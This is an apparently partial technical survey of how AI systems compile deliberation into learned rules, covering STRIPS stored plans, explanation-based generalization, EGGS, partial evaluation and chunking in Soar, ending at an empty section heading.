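# Compiling deliberation into learned rules: chunking, explanation-based learning and the utility problem

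## Why an agent would store the results of its deliberation

An agent can often work out what to do by deliberating, that is, by reasoning or searching at the moment of decision. Compilation stores the result as a rule that the agent can apply in similar situations without repeating the reasoning. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology have built systems that do this since the early 1970s, almost always for the same reason. Deliberation is slow and problems recur in slightly altered form, so an agent that doesn't store its solutions has to repeat the whole process each time.

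Compiled rules take time to test, and testing a large enough store of them can take longer than the reasoning they replace. An inspector also can no longer follow the chain of reasoning, because a single rule now fires in its place.

### Rules, working memory and matching

Many of these systems hold their knowledge as production rules. A production rule is an if-then rule whose conditions refer to working memory, the store of facts the agent is currently using, and whose actions change that memory. Suppose a robot's working memory holds four facts:

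- The robot is in room R1.
- Box B1 is in room R2.
- Door D1 connects R1 and R2.
- Door D2 connects R2 and R3.

Suppose also that the robot has this rule: if the robot is in room *x*, and a box is in room *y*, and door *d* connects *x* and *y*, then propose going through *d*. Matching means finding values for the variables *x*, *y* and *d* that make all three conditions true together. The first fact gives *x* = R1 and the second gives *y* = R2. D1 connects those rooms but D2 does not, so *d* = D1. The rule fires and adds to working memory a proposal to go through D1.

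With four facts, the work is trivial. With ten boxes and twenty doors, a matcher that tried every pairing would have to check 200 of them for this one rule. This work, called the match cost, would be needed even if no door fitted and the rule never fired.

Soar, which recurs throughout the literature on compilation, works this way. It is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes intended to support behaviour across many tasks. Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes its working memory as a connected graph of elements, each with an identifier, an attribute and a value, so the first fact above might become (robot, room, R1). Working memory can hold any number of elements. Rules are stored in a separate long-term memory. According to *Score* (2023), which describes a rule engine modelled partly on Soar, Soar's rules fire until no more can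 fire. They add to the current state and suggest operators, the actions among which the system then chooses.

### Searching and recognizing

Now the robot has to bring the box into R1. If it has no relevant rule, it can search. It lists the actions open to it, works out the situation each would lead to, and repeats the process from each of those situations until some sequence reaches the goal. If three actions are open at every step, there are 9 sequences of two actions, 59,049 of ten and almost 3.5 billion of twenty. In general, *b* options at each step give *b*^*d* sequences of length *d*. Good guidance lowers *b*, which helps a great deal, but the number of sequences still grows rapidly with length unless *b* is close to 1.

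An agent that has met the problem before can store a rule for it, such as "if the box is in the next room and the goal is to have it here, go through the door and push the box back." It matches the rule against working memory and acts. This saves the effort that search spends on branches that lead nowhere, which is nearly all of the effort in a hard problem, although the solution is no shorter than the one search would have found.

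An agent can have all the information it needs to solve a problem and still be unable to compute the solution. In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) imagined an ideal chess player who knows the outcome of every possible game as soon as it is told the rules, because the rules determine those outcomes. No real player or program can carry out that computation. Tadepalli and Natarajan extend the point beyond chess in *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*. They say that in most domains that interest speedup learning researchers, solving problems without such learning is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow.

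The same agent can both search and recognize. When Soar's rules don't determine a unique choice of operator, Soar reaches what its designers call an impasse. *NL2GenSym* (2025) describes how Soar then creates a substate, a separate context in which it applies the same decision cycle to the obstacle. If Soar already has knowledge that settles the choice, it doesn't need the substate.

### The stored plans of STRIPS

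STRIPS was a planner that controlled a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It described each action by the facts that had to hold beforehand, the facts the action added and the facts it deleted, and it searched for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extended STRIPS to store the plans it found. They called each stored plan a MACROP, short for macro-operator, and the planner could use the whole sequence as a single action.

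Fikes and colleagues' main example is the box-fetching task. STRIPS found a plan to go through door D1 from R1 into R2, then push BOX1 through D1 from R2 into R1. Stored in that form, the plan is useful only to a robot that often has to fetch the same box through the same door. Fikes and colleagues gave two reasons for not simply replacing each constant with a variable. First, some constants have to stay. If the second action could only push objects from R2 into R1, a plan with a variable in place of R2 would fail in every other room. Second, the new plan would still require the robot to start in the room where the box is to end up, which is unnecessary.

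Their procedure first replaced every occurrence of a constant with its own variable, even where the same constant occurred twice, which made the plan far too general. STRIPS then repeated its proofs that each action was possible, step for step, with the variables in place of the constants. Wherever a proof required two variables to stand for the same thing, the procedure merged them. The box-fetching plan became a plan to go from one room into a second, then push an object from the second room into a third. Only the second room had to be the same in both actions, and the object no longer had to be a box.

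Even this procedure could generalize too far. From a plan that pushed two boxes to different places, it produced a general plan in which the variables for the two boxes could stand for the same box. STRIPS would then have treated the plan as a way to put one object in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues fixed this by making the effect of the first push conditional on the two boxes being different.

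STRIPS stored each general plan in a table that recorded, for every action, which of the facts it needed came from the starting situation and which came from earlier actions. The planner could therefore reuse a useful part of a plan without the rest. When the robot found a box blocking the door to its target room, the program that supervised it used the same table to find another way to satisfy the plan's conditions, and sent the robot through a fourth room. A rule giving only the starting conditions and the final effect would not have contained enough information for that.

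Fikes and colleagues measured the benefit by running a sequence of five problems with and without stored plans. The times below are in minutes and seconds and include the time spent generalizing the new plan in both conditions. Nodes are the points in the search tree that the planner generated.

| Problem | Time without stored plans | Nodes | Time with stored plans | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
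| 1 | 3:05 | 10 | 3:05 | 10 |
| 2 | 9:42 | 33 | 3:54 | 9 |
| 3 | 7:03 | 22 | 6:34 | 14 |
| 4 | 14:09 | 51 | 4:37 | 9 |
| 5 | not solved | – | 9:13 | 14 |

The fifth problem needed a plan of eleven actions, which STRIPS could find only by combining two stored plans. This is good evidence that stored plans can help. It is only weak evidence of how often they will, because the researchers designed the sequence of problems to illustrate the uses of stored plans, and each problem resembled the ones before it.

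The figures also contain an early sign of trouble, because search with stored plans apparently took fewer steps but more time per step. On the third problem the planner generated about a third fewer nodes but finished only half a minute sooner. Excluding the time spent on generalizing, STRIPS took about 16 seconds per node on that problem without stored plans and about 23 with them. On the fourth problem it took about 15 and 20. Fikes and colleagues did not draw attention to this slowdown, but they did warn that a large stored plan might have too many preconditions for the planner to prove, and that a system that never forgot would risk being "swamped by an ever-increasing repertoire of stored plans". STRIPS already deleted any plan that a newer one wholly contained. They suggested dropping rarely used plans as well, but had not tried it.

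### Three lines of work in the 1980s

Several lines of research revived the idea in the 1980s. *Explanation-Based Learning* (Ellman, 1987), a survey written while the field was still forming, traces the field's origins through STRIPS to Saul Amarel's 1968 work on combining operators and to George Miller's 1956 psychological studies of chunking.

Explanation-based learning grew out of research on learning from examples. In 1981, Gerald DeJong proposed that a program could read a story, explain its events and keep the explanation as a general schema. Tom Mitchell and Paul Utgoff built LEX-II, which solved symbolic integration problems. After each success, it worked out the class of problems on which the same step would be useful. Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell brought chunking into artificial intelligence, and it became the learning mechanism of Soar, which builds a new production rule when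 reasoning in a substate returns a result. John Anderson's ACT\*, a theory of human cognition written as a program, had a mechanism he called knowledge compilation, which collapses a sequence of production rules into one rule with the same effect.

One of the three groups wanted justified generalizations, another a general problem solver, and the third a model of human skill, but their mechanisms were similar. Ellman counted chunking systems among the kinds of explanation-based program he surveyed, and he judged that the differences between these kinds were largely a matter of interpretation.

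### Faster, but does the agent know more?

Most machine learning is inductive, meaning that the program infers a general rule from many examples. Compilation can work from one example because the agent already has a domain theory, a set of rules and facts it can use to explain the example's outcome.

Ellman illustrates this with the card game hearts, in which players lose a point for each heart they take. A student watches a teacher who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts when another player leads the eight. The teacher plays the seven. The student reasons that it is best to lose a trick containing hearts and to get rid of high cards, and that the seven is the highest card certain to lose. The explanation doesn't use the score, the number of the trick or the teacher's cards in other suits, so the student drops them and keeps a rule: when a trick contains hearts, play the highest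 legal card that is guaranteed to lose. Later the student uses the rule to choose the eight of spades from a hand that also holds the ace and the four, when the ten is led. An inductive learner would have needed many hands to discover that the score did not matter.

Induction, by contrast, produces rules that its examples do not imply. In Dietterich's illustration, a program called AQ11 is given three examples: a small red square is pretty, a big black circle is pretty, and a small black circle is not. It infers that everything big or red is pretty. "Big or square" fits the examples just as well, so AQ11 chooses between rules by preferring certain forms, such as those with the fewest alternatives. The resulting rules can be useful: from 290 examples of diseased soybean plants, AQ11 produced rules for diagnosing 15 diseases. But it had no way of deriving those rules before it was given the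 examples.

The hearts student could have derived the rule before seeing any cards. Similarly, LEX, the predecessor of LEX-II, began with the standard operators of integration and could solve any solvable problem given enough time and space. Dietterich observed that practice changed only its speed. He called this symbol level learning, in which performance improves but the knowledge one would ascribe to the system, including everything that follows from what it was given, stays the same. In *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues (2021) make the same point about this use of chunking in Soar, which acquires only what lies within the deductive closure of the system's knowledge, the set of everything that can be deduced from it.

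One objection is that this standard leads to an absurd conclusion, that a chess grandmaster knows no more than a beginner who has just read the rules. Dietterich agreed that this was unsatisfying and divided the grandmaster into two parts. One part knows the rules and could in principle search to the end of the game, and the other is a store of recognized board positions. The store gains knowledge over years of study, although the grandmaster as a whole gains only speed. Whether compilation counts as learning something new therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The distinction between gaining knowledge and gaining speed matters less for an agent with limited time. The STRIPS planner, for example, could not solve the fifth problem even though the solution followed from knowledge it already had.

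With speed-up learning, an agent may also lose the ability to solve some problems. Tadepalli and Natarajan's definition requires that the learned problem solver's running time grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, but allows the solver to fail on a small proportion of the problems its teacher could solve. Their learner generalizes from a random sample of solved problems, and that sample may be unrepresentative. A rule derived from a single explanation instead inherits any error in the domain theory, and a fault in the generalizing step can make it too broad, as in the example of the two boxes in one place.

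But the deductive origin of a compiled rule has a practical advantage. As long as the agent can still deliberate, it can check the rule by running the original reasoning on a new case and comparing the answers. AQ11's rule about pretty objects can only be tested against more objects.

The whole job then has six steps:

1. Explain: record how the result followed from the situation, as a proof or as a trace of the rules that fired.
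2. Generalize: remove the details on which the explanation did not depend, and state what remains as conditions that the agent can test cheaply.
3. Check: find out whether the rule applies in situations where deliberation would have given a different answer.
4. Price: compare the average time the rule saves with the average time the agent spends testing it.
5. Keep or drop: decide whether the rule earns its place among the others in the store.
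6. Inspect: establish what the agent's rules, and any surviving record of where they came from, reveal about why it acts as it does.

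## Turning one solved case into a general rule: explanation-based generalization

The STRIPS researchers designed their generalizing procedure for robot plans. By the mid-1980s other groups had built similar procedures for integration problems, stories and electronic circuits. In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) proposed a single method to cover them all. The method explains one solved case by proving that it is an instance of some concept, then generalizes the proof into a rule. These are the first two steps of the job.

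### The four inputs

Their main example is a program that has to learn when it is safe to stack one object on another. Someone shows the program a red box standing on a blue end table. The program needs four inputs:

- The goal concept is a definition of what the program should learn to recognize. Here, it is safe to stack *x* on *y* if *y* is not fragile or if *x* is lighter than *y*.
- The training example describes one case that fits the concept. OBJ1 is a red box with volume 1 and density 0.1. OBJ2 is a blue end table. OBJ1 is on OBJ2, and each object has an owner.
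- The domain theory has three rules and one fact. An object's weight is its volume times its density. One object is lighter than another if its weight is less. An end table weighs 5 by default. The number 0.1 is less than 5.
- The operationality criterion is the requirement that the learned rule use only terms the agent can test cheaply. Here those are the terms that describe examples, such as volume, density and colour, and a few others that are easy to evaluate, such as "less than".

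Without the operationality criterion, the program would have nothing to learn and could return the goal concept unchanged, because it is already a correct and fully general definition. But the program cannot directly test whether one object is lighter than another, because the descriptions it receives give volumes and densities.

The criterion matters even more in LEX-II, the integration program. Its goal concept is the class of problems on which a given operator is useful, which depends on whether the problem the operator produces is solvable. To test that, the program would have to try to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues noted that a rule with such a condition would slow the problem solver.

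### Explaining the example

The program first proves from the domain theory that the example fits the goal concept:

1. OBJ1 has volume 1 and density 0.1, so it weighs 0.1.
2. OBJ2 is an end table, so by default it weighs 5.
3. Since 0.1 is less than 5, OBJ1 is lighter than OBJ2.
4. It is therefore safe to stack OBJ1 on OBJ2.

The proof has to continue until every branch ends in something the agent can test easily. This one uses only the volume and density of OBJ1 and the fact that OBJ2 is an end table. It leaves out the objects' colours and owners, the fact that OBJ1 is a box, and even the fact that OBJ1 is standing on the table.

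### Regressing the goal through the explanation

The proof shows that volume matters, but not which volumes would work. The program finds these by goal regression. It starts from the goal, with variables in place of the two objects, and works back through the rules in the proof. At each rule, it matches the condition to be established with the rule's conclusion, records what the variables must stand for, and replaces the condition with the rule's own conditions.

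| Condition to establish | Rule used in the proof | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to stack *x* on *y* | A lighter object is safe to stack | *x* is lighter than *y* |
| *x* is lighter than *y* | Compare the weights | *x* weighs *w*, *y* weighs *u*, and *w* < *u* |
| *x* weighs *w* | Weight is volume times density | *x* has volume *v* and density *d*, so *w* = *v* × *d* |
| *y* weighs *u* | An end table weighs 5 | *y* is an end table, so *u* = 5 |
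| *w* < *u* | None applies | *v* × *d* < 5 |

The remaining conditions make up the rule: if *x* has volume *v* and density *d*, *y* is an end table, and *v* × *d* is less than 5, then it is safe to stack *x* on *y*. The rule applies to a crate of volume 40 and density 0.1, which weighs 4, but not to one of volume 60 and the same density.

The program derives the condition on *v* × *d* by combining two parts of the proof, since the condition appears nowhere in the example. It did not have to test other relations between the objects, such as whether their owners are of different sexes. Inductive programs usually try simple features before complex ones, so they would have to reject a vast number of irrelevant features before reaching this product. Replacing each constant in the example with a variable, as several earlier programs did, including one of Mitchell's own, would not have produced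 it either. That shortcut happens to work on some problems, such as learning to recognize a cup by its flat bottom, its handle and its upward-pointing hollow.

The same effect appears in LEX-II's problems. Suppose LEX-II has solved the integral of 7*x*² by moving the 7 outside the integral sign and then applying the power rule. Regression through those two operators gives the class of integrals that the same steps solve, namely those of a constant times *x* raised to any real power except −1. LEX-II could not have found the exception from the example alone, because it comes from the power rule, which does not work for 1/*x*.

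In its full form, goal regression finds the weakest conditions under which a rule gives the desired conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues used a narrower version that follows only the route the proof took. The stacking proof relied on weight, so the learned rule does not cover sturdy tables lighter than the box. It also covers only end tables. The rule's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so when they fail, the agent still has to go back to the domain theory to find out whether stacking is safe.

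### A guarantee relative to the domain theory

The rule follows deductively from the domain theory and the goal concept, so it is correct if they are. But the theory assigns end tables a default weight, so if one weighs only 2, the rule will still approve stacking a heavier box of weight 4 on it. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that the theory can also be inconsistent, because when an end table's volume and density are known, multiplying them gives one weight and the default gives another. The compiled rule tests only whether *y* is an end table, so it would ignore those measurements even if they were in working memory.

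The goal concept needs the same scrutiny, because under the definition above it is safe to put a brick on a glass vase slightly heavier than the brick.

Ellman saw an advantage in keeping these assumptions in a domain theory, because an expert can read the theory and find the mistake about end tables before the program learns anything. The assumptions of inductive programs, such as a restricted vocabulary for their rules, are hard to read as claims about the world, and people can usually judge them only by how well they fit the examples. Mitchell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a complete and correct domain theory for most real tasks.

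### DeJong and Mooney's objections

In *Explanation-Based Learning: An Alternative View*, published in the next issue of the same journal, DeJong and Mooney (1986) accepted the general approach but argued for several changes to the method. Their group at Illinois worked on stories and robot assembly, where explanations are longer and messier than in the stacking problem.

They thought the operationality criterion should not be a list of terms that are easy to evaluate. Mitchell and colleagues had not explained how to choose the terms or how easy a test had to be. More fundamentally, the difficulty of a test depends on what the term applies to. It is easy to tell whether "2 + 2 = 4" is provable, but in 1986 nobody could tell whether Fermat's last theorem was. Volume is easy to find for a simple box but hard for an irregular solid. A list limited to terms that are easy to evaluate in every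 case would have to leave out volume and density, and the program could not then learn the stacking rule.

DeJong and Mooney proposed to derive the criterion from the problem solver itself. A goal would count as operational if the system already had a schema, or stored general plan, for achieving it, so the set of operational goals would grow as the system learned. Hirsh (1988), in *Reasoning About Operationality for Explanation-Based Learning*, instead described a program called ROE, which proves that the terms in a new rule take little computation to test for the training example, generalizes that proof as well, and adds the resulting conditions to the rule. In the stacking case, such a condition might restrict the rule to objects with simple shapes.

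Their objection about schemata came from a program that learns from stories. In one story, John points a gun at Mary, drives her to his hotel and locks her in his room. He telephones her father Fred, a millionaire, and exchanges her for $250,000 at a restaurant. Fred agrees because he learns from the call that paying will free her, so the call is part of the explanation. The method of Mitchell and colleagues would therefore produce a concept of kidnapping that requires a telephone, although a letter would have worked as well, and that requires the victim to be the payer's daughter.

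DeJong and Mooney's procedure removes such details using the system's existing knowledge. The gun, the car and the locked room form an ordinary instance of a schema for capturing someone, so the procedure keeps "capture" and discards the rest. It replaces telephoning with communicating, and fatherhood with a close relationship. In the final schema, one person captures another and tells a third, who has money but values the captive's freedom more. The captor and the third person then exchange the money for the captive's freedom.

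This objection is partly about the choice of inputs. If the domain theory treats telephoning as one way of communicating, a designer could add "communicate" to the list of operational terms, and the proof would stop there. But the designer would have to anticipate every such term before the program read any stories.

Changing the rule's terms would not help when the structure of the explanation makes the rule too narrow. Suppose the domain theory also gives ashtrays a default weight of 1. A program that reasons from the theory can then infer that an ashtray of unknown density is safe to stack on an end table, but the learned rule doesn't cover this case because it requires the weight of *x* to be calculated from its volume and density.

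Fixed structure causes more trouble when a program learns by watching someone else. In DeJong and Mooney's assembly example, a robot arm learns to build a miniature bench from a demonstration. The demonstrator lifts the top piece, moves it sideways, rotates it and lowers it into place. The lift, sideways movement and lowering all use a slow command that keeps the piece level along a straight line, which requires solving the arm's equations of motion at many points. A faster command that requires solving them only once could replace everything before the final lowering. The robot's domain theory includes that command, but the learned plan keeps all the demonstrated actions because they all contribute to the explanation.

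DeJong and Mooney therefore treated the demonstration as a hint about how to build an explanation, and added a step that replaces any part of the explanation for which the system has a more efficient schema. They argued that observation is still worthwhile because understanding a complicated solution is far easier than finding one. *An Explanation-Based Approach to Generalizing Number* (Shavlik and DeJong, 1987) describes another way to change the explanation's structure. The system detects certain rules that can apply repeatedly and builds a rule for any number of repetitions. Otherwise, an explanation that applies a rule three times would produce a rule for exactly three applications.

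### A gap in regression, and EGGS

DeJong and Mooney also found a technical fault in the published regression procedure. They gave it a domain theory with four rules:

- If *a* hates *b*, *a* possesses *c* and *c* is a weapon, then *a* kills *b*.
- If *w* is depressed, then *w* hates *w*.
- If *u* buys *v*, then *u* possesses *v*.
- If *z* is a gun, then *z* is a weapon.

Given that John is depressed and has bought a gun, the theory implies that he kills himself. To generalize the proof, the procedure regresses the goal "*x* kills *y*" through the rules used in the proof. The first rule gives the conditions that *x* hates *y*, *x* possesses *c* and *c* is a weapon. The second rule covers only people who hate themselves, so *x* and *y* must be the same person. The remaining conditions are that *y* is depressed and has bought *c*, and that *c* is a gun.

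The published procedure applied that substitution to the conditions but left the conclusion as "*x* kills *y*". Taken literally, the resulting rule means that if *y* is depressed and has bought a gun, anyone kills *y*. This rule is too general, and the domain theory does not imply it. The remedy, which Sridhar Mahadevan had described in 1985, is to run the proof forward again from the general conditions. This gives the correct conclusion that *y* kills *y*.

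Mooney and Bennett (1986), in *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer*, presented a procedure that needs no second pass. They called it EGGS, for Explanation Generalization using Global Substitution. EGGS keeps the rules of the proof in their general form, each with its own variables, and maintains one list of substitutions for the whole proof. Wherever the proof uses the conclusion of one rule as a condition of another, EGGS unifies the two: it finds the least restrictive substitution that makes them identical, given the list so far. In the example above it works as follows:

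1. "*a* hates *b*" must match "*w* hates *w*", so *a* and *b* both become *w*.
2. "*w* possesses *c*" must match "*u* possesses *v*", so *u* becomes *w* and *c* becomes *v*.
3. "*v* is a weapon" must match "*z* is a weapon", so *v* becomes *z*.

EGGS then applies the completed list to every statement in the proof, including the conclusion. The resulting rule is that if *w* is depressed and buys *z*, and *z* is a gun, then *w* kills *w*.

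Mooney and Bennett restated the STRIPS procedure and goal regression in the same terms and argued that all three procedures reach the same general explanation, provided that regression includes its forward pass. The procedures differ in how much work they require, and the table gives the counts for a proof with *p* statements and *e* matches between rules, and for the proof above, where *p* is 10 and *e* is 3.

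| Procedure | Unifications | Applications of a substitution | In this proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | *e* | *e* × *p* | 3 and 30 |
| Regression with forward pass | 2*e* | at least 2*p* | 6 and at least 20 |
| EGGS | *e* | *e* + *p* | 3 and 13 |

These comparisons are rough, as Mooney and Bennett acknowledged, because some unifications take much longer than others. EGGS is also convenient because a program can update the list while still building the proof.

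They ran EGGS on the stacking and cup problems, the STRIPS box-fetching plan, integration, logic proofs, stories and circuit design. In the circuit example, a designer had built the function "(*a* or *b*) and (*c* or *d*)" from three gates. The proof that the circuit worked did not depend on what the first two gates computed before inverting the result, so EGGS produced a design for combining any two signals with "and". Only replacing constants with variables would have kept the two "or"s. The range of domains supports the claim that one procedure can work in all of them, although most of the examples came from earlier systems that had already generalized them.

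### Partial evaluation with an example as a guide

Partial evaluation is a technique for specializing computer programs. A partial evaluator takes a program and some of its input, does all the computation that this input allows, and keeps what remains as a new program. For example, if a program raises *x* to the power *n* and *n* is known to be 3, the partial evaluator can produce a program that just computes *x* × *x* × *x*.

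A logic program consists of if-then rules, much like a domain theory. A partial evaluator specializes the program by replacing a condition with the conditions of a rule that concludes it, carrying the substitutions along. Each step in the regression table above is a replacement of this kind. Van Harmelen and Bundy (1988) stated the equivalence in the title of their paper, *Explanation-Based Generalisation = Partial Evaluation*. The domain theory is the program, the goal concept is the query, and the operationality criterion determines where to stop replacing conditions.

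The example is what distinguishes the two in practice. Without it, a partial evaluator has to follow every rule that could apply. The stacking theory has two ways to find a weight, which gives four combinations even if one leaves out the part of the goal concept about fragility:

| Weight of *x* | Weight of *y* | Condition for stacking *x* on *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Volume times density | Default for an end table | *v* × *d* < 5 |
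| Volume times density | Volume times density | *v* × *d* < *v*′ × *d*′ |
| Default for an end table | Volume times density | 5 < *v*′ × *d*′ |
| Default for an end table | Default for an end table | 5 < 5, which is never true |

The example of the box and the end table matches the first row, so the program never considers the others. If there were ten ways to find a weight, there would be a hundred combinations. In LEX-II the expansion could go on forever, because the theory defines a problem as solvable if some operator turns it into a solved problem or into another solvable one. A solved example has a proof of finite length, so the program can stop where that proof ends.

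The theory alone therefore justifies the rule, and the example indicates which rules are likely to be useful. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not need examples in principle, and illustrated their value with the cup problem. A program that expanded the definition of a cup without examples would in effect design every possible kind of cup, most of which a vision system would never encounter.

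The rule from one example covers only cases with the same explanation, so the agent has to keep the original definition and fall back on it whenever the rule fails, wasting the time spent testing the rule. A full partial evaluation covers everything the definition covers, so the program can discard the definition. *Lazy Partial Evaluation* (1992) describes a compromise that generalizes and stores the work done on failed proofs as well as successful ones. Together, the explored proofs are equivalent to the original definition and can replace it, without the potentially vast memory that full partial evaluation needs.

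### How far to expand the terms of a rule

The designer still has to decide where to stop the expansion. In the stacking problem, regression could have stopped at any of several points, and each would have given a valid rule. The last column shows whether each rule covers the ashtray of unknown density.

| Conditions of the rule | Work left when the agent tests it | Ashtray on an end table |
|---|---|---|
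| *x* is lighter than *y* | Find both weights and compare them | Covered |
| *x* weighs *w*, *y* is an end table, *w* < 5 | Find the weight of *x* and compare it with 5 | Covered |
| *x* has volume *v* and density *d*, *y* is an end table, *v* × *d* < 5 | Multiply and compare | Not covered |

Further expansion moves more of the reasoning into the rule and leaves the agent less to work out when it tests the rule, but the rule then covers fewer cases. The best stopping point depends on what information the agent gets directly. A robot with a scale in its gripper can read the weight of *x*, so it gains nothing from a rule about volume and density. Without the last rule, a program that receives only volumes and densities has to repeat part of the proof every time.

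DeJong and Mooney's version of the generalizer lets the designer move the stopping point after the proof is complete. If the agent can easily recognize weapons of any kind, the generalizer removes the step from "gun" to "weapon" and retracts the substitution that came with it. The rule then applies to a depressed person who buys any weapon. Mooney and Bennett did something similar with a story about a man who burns down his insured warehouse. The program needed the fact that the building was a warehouse to infer that it could burn, but the general version requires only that the object be inanimate and flammable.

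From the kidnapping story, the system could store a schema for kidnapping, for bargaining for money, or for bargaining for wealth of any kind. DeJong's criteria for choosing included whether the situation was likely to recur and whether the new schema was more efficient than the existing ones. Neither can be determined from a fixed list of operational terms. Richard Keller's METALEX program instead ran the integration solver with each candidate definition to see whether it met a performance target. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) required that the total benefit of applying a learned rule outweigh the total computation spent testing it.

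## Chunking in Soar, step by step

Soar builds a rule when its reasoning in a substate returns a result to a higher level, so what it learns depends on where its existing knowledge runs out. Unlike the method of Mitchell and colleagues, chunking does not require anyone to supply a goal concept or a training example.

### Operators, preferences and impasses

Soar's designers assume that all deliberate, goal-directed behaviour consists of choosing operators and applying them to a state, as the Soar manual explains. The state is the description of the current situation in working memory. An operator changes it, either by sending a command to the outside world or by editing working memory directly. Each decision cycle has five phases:

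1. Input: new sensory data enter working memory.
2. Proposal: rules draw inferences about the state, propose operators and compare them, until no more rules can fire.
3. Decision: Soar selects one operator, or detects an impasse.
4. Application: rules that test for the selected operator fire and change the state.
5. Output: Soar sends any commands to the environment.

Rules only create preferences about operators, for example that an operator is acceptable, that it is better than another, that Soar should reject it, or that the choice between two operators doesn't matter. A fixed procedure then combines all the preferences, so no rule selects an operator by itself.

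In the manual's main example, blocks A, B and C stand on a table and the agent has to build a tower with A on top and C at the bottom. Each block can go onto either of the other two, so the rules propose six operators. The example program marks all six as equally good, and Soar picks one at random. Without those marks, Soar would have no basis for choosing among the six and would reach one of the four kinds of impasse.

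| Impasse | Cause | What can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Nothing separates two or more acceptable operators | A preference that favours one, removes the others or makes them equal |
| Conflict | The preferences contradict each other, such as A better than B and B better than A | A preference that requires one operator or removes the other |
| Constraint failure | Several operators are required, or one is both required and prohibited | Changes that withdraw all but one of the clashing preferences |
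| No change | No operator is available, or Soar has selected one but has no rules that apply it | A new operator, or changes to the state that carry out the selected one |

At an impasse, Soar creates a substate that contains a link to the state where the impasse arose, called the superstate. To break a tie, Soar might use the substate to try each move in a copy of the situation and compare the outcomes. If it lacks rules for applying an operator, it might carry the operator out in smaller steps. This reasoning can reach another impasse, in which case Soar creates another substate below the first.

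When the impasse ends, Soar deletes everything it built in the substate except the results. A result is a fact or preference that a rule created in the substate and that is linked to a higher state. Some impasses end without a result. In the manual's example, an agent is deciding whether to move block A or block B onto C when a child throws A out of a window. The question no longer matters, so Soar deletes the substate and learns nothing from it.

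### From a result to a rule

Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the manual's chapter on chunking, describes what happens when a result appears. Soar does not wait for the impasse to end. It goes through these steps straight away:

1. It collects the result, along with any structure that the result connects to the higher state. If a substate builds a description of an operator piece by piece and then proposes that operator to the superstate, the whole description becomes part of the result. These facts become the rule's actions.
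2. It traces the result backwards through the rule firings that led to it.
3. It makes a condition out of each test, found along the way, of a fact that belongs to the superstate.
4. It replaces constants with variables where the reasoning allows.
5. It adds any restrictions that the reasoning placed on those variables, merges redundant conditions and puts the conditions in an order that should make matching efficient.
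6. It adds the rule to long-term memory, unless an identical rule is already there.

In the second step, backtracing, Soar uses a record of every rule firing in the substate, which includes the facts that matched the rule's conditions and the earlier firings that created those facts. Soar starts from the firing that produced the result and looks at each fact that the rule tested. If the fact belongs to the superstate, the trace stops there. If a rule created the fact in the substate, Soar traces that rule's firing in the same way. The trace never reaches a line of search that contributed nothing to the result, so that search adds no conditions to the learned rule.

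A new chunk matches the facts from which Soar built it. If a chunk that proposes an operator fired on those facts, it would propose the same operator a second time. Soar therefore treats a new chunk as having already fired on them, but the chunk can fire on other facts immediately.

Soar does much of this analysis even when learning is off, because it must determine how long a result should last. A change made by applying an operator persists until something removes it, while an inference lasts only as long as its conditions hold. Soar determines which applies by tracing how the result was produced and building a temporary rule called a justification. The justification refers to the particular objects involved, and Soar removes it once its conditions stop matching.

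### Five rule firings become one rule

The manual works through a chunk from a version of the blocks world in which the agent controls a gripper. The agent has selected an operator for picking up a block, but it has no rule that applies the operator directly. This is a no-change impasse, and in the substate the agent breaks the operator down into movements of the gripper. Five rules fire before the first movement:

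1. One rule links the substate to the top state, the outermost state, which holds the facts about the blocks and the gripper.
2. Another names the substate "pick-up", after the operator that the agent is trying to apply.
3. A third records which block the agent has to move.
4. A fourth proposes an operator for moving the gripper above that block.
5. Once Soar has selected that operator, a fifth rule applies it by writing a command and a destination to the output link, the part of working memory from which Soar sends commands to the environment.

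The command and its destination are the results. Backtracing begins at the fifth firing, which tested seven facts. Three lead from the top state to the gripper's place on the output link and become conditions. The other four were local to the substate: the selected operator, its name, its destination and the link to the top state. The fourth firing had created the selected operator, its name and its destination, so Soar backtraces through that firing next. It tested nine facts, five of which belonged to the top state. The local ones lead back to the first three firings.

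| Fact tested in the substate | Where it belonged | What happens to it in the chunk |
|---|---|---|
| The block is clear | Top state | Becomes a condition |
| There is a gripper, and it is raised, empty and above something other than the block | Top state | Becomes four conditions |
| The output link has a place for gripper commands | Top state | Becomes three conditions |
| The substate is called "pick-up" | Substate | Gives way to a test of the operator's name in the superstate |
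| The agent has to move this block | Substate | Gives way to a test of the block named in that operator |
| The substate has a link to the top state | Substate | Gives way to a test of the superstate's own link |
| The selected operator moves the gripper above the block | Substate | Disappears |

The fourth and fifth firings therefore supply eight conditions. The first three supply the other six: the link from the superstate to the top state, three tests of the pick-up operator, and two conditions that together exclude states where the selected operator is named "evaluate-operator". The finished chunk has 14 conditions and two actions. It commands the gripper to move above block *b* if the agent has selected an operator to pick up *b*, *b* is clear, and the gripper is raised, empty and above something other than *b*.

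The next time the agent selects the pick-up operator in such a situation, the chunk issues the command without a substate. The chunk does not include the intermediate step in which the agent proposed and selected a gripper movement.

A chunk's conditions depend on where the facts were as well as on whether the reasoning used them. Designers can use this to help an agent learn from instructions. If the instructions are in the superstate, the chunk will test for them, and the agent will need to receive them again every time it does the task. The manual suggests storing the instructions in long-term memory first and recalling them directly into the substate. Soar then treats them as local, so the chunk doesn't test for them. However, the resulting rule can easily apply too widely unless the reasoning also tests the superstate objects that the instructions refer to.

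### Which constants become variables

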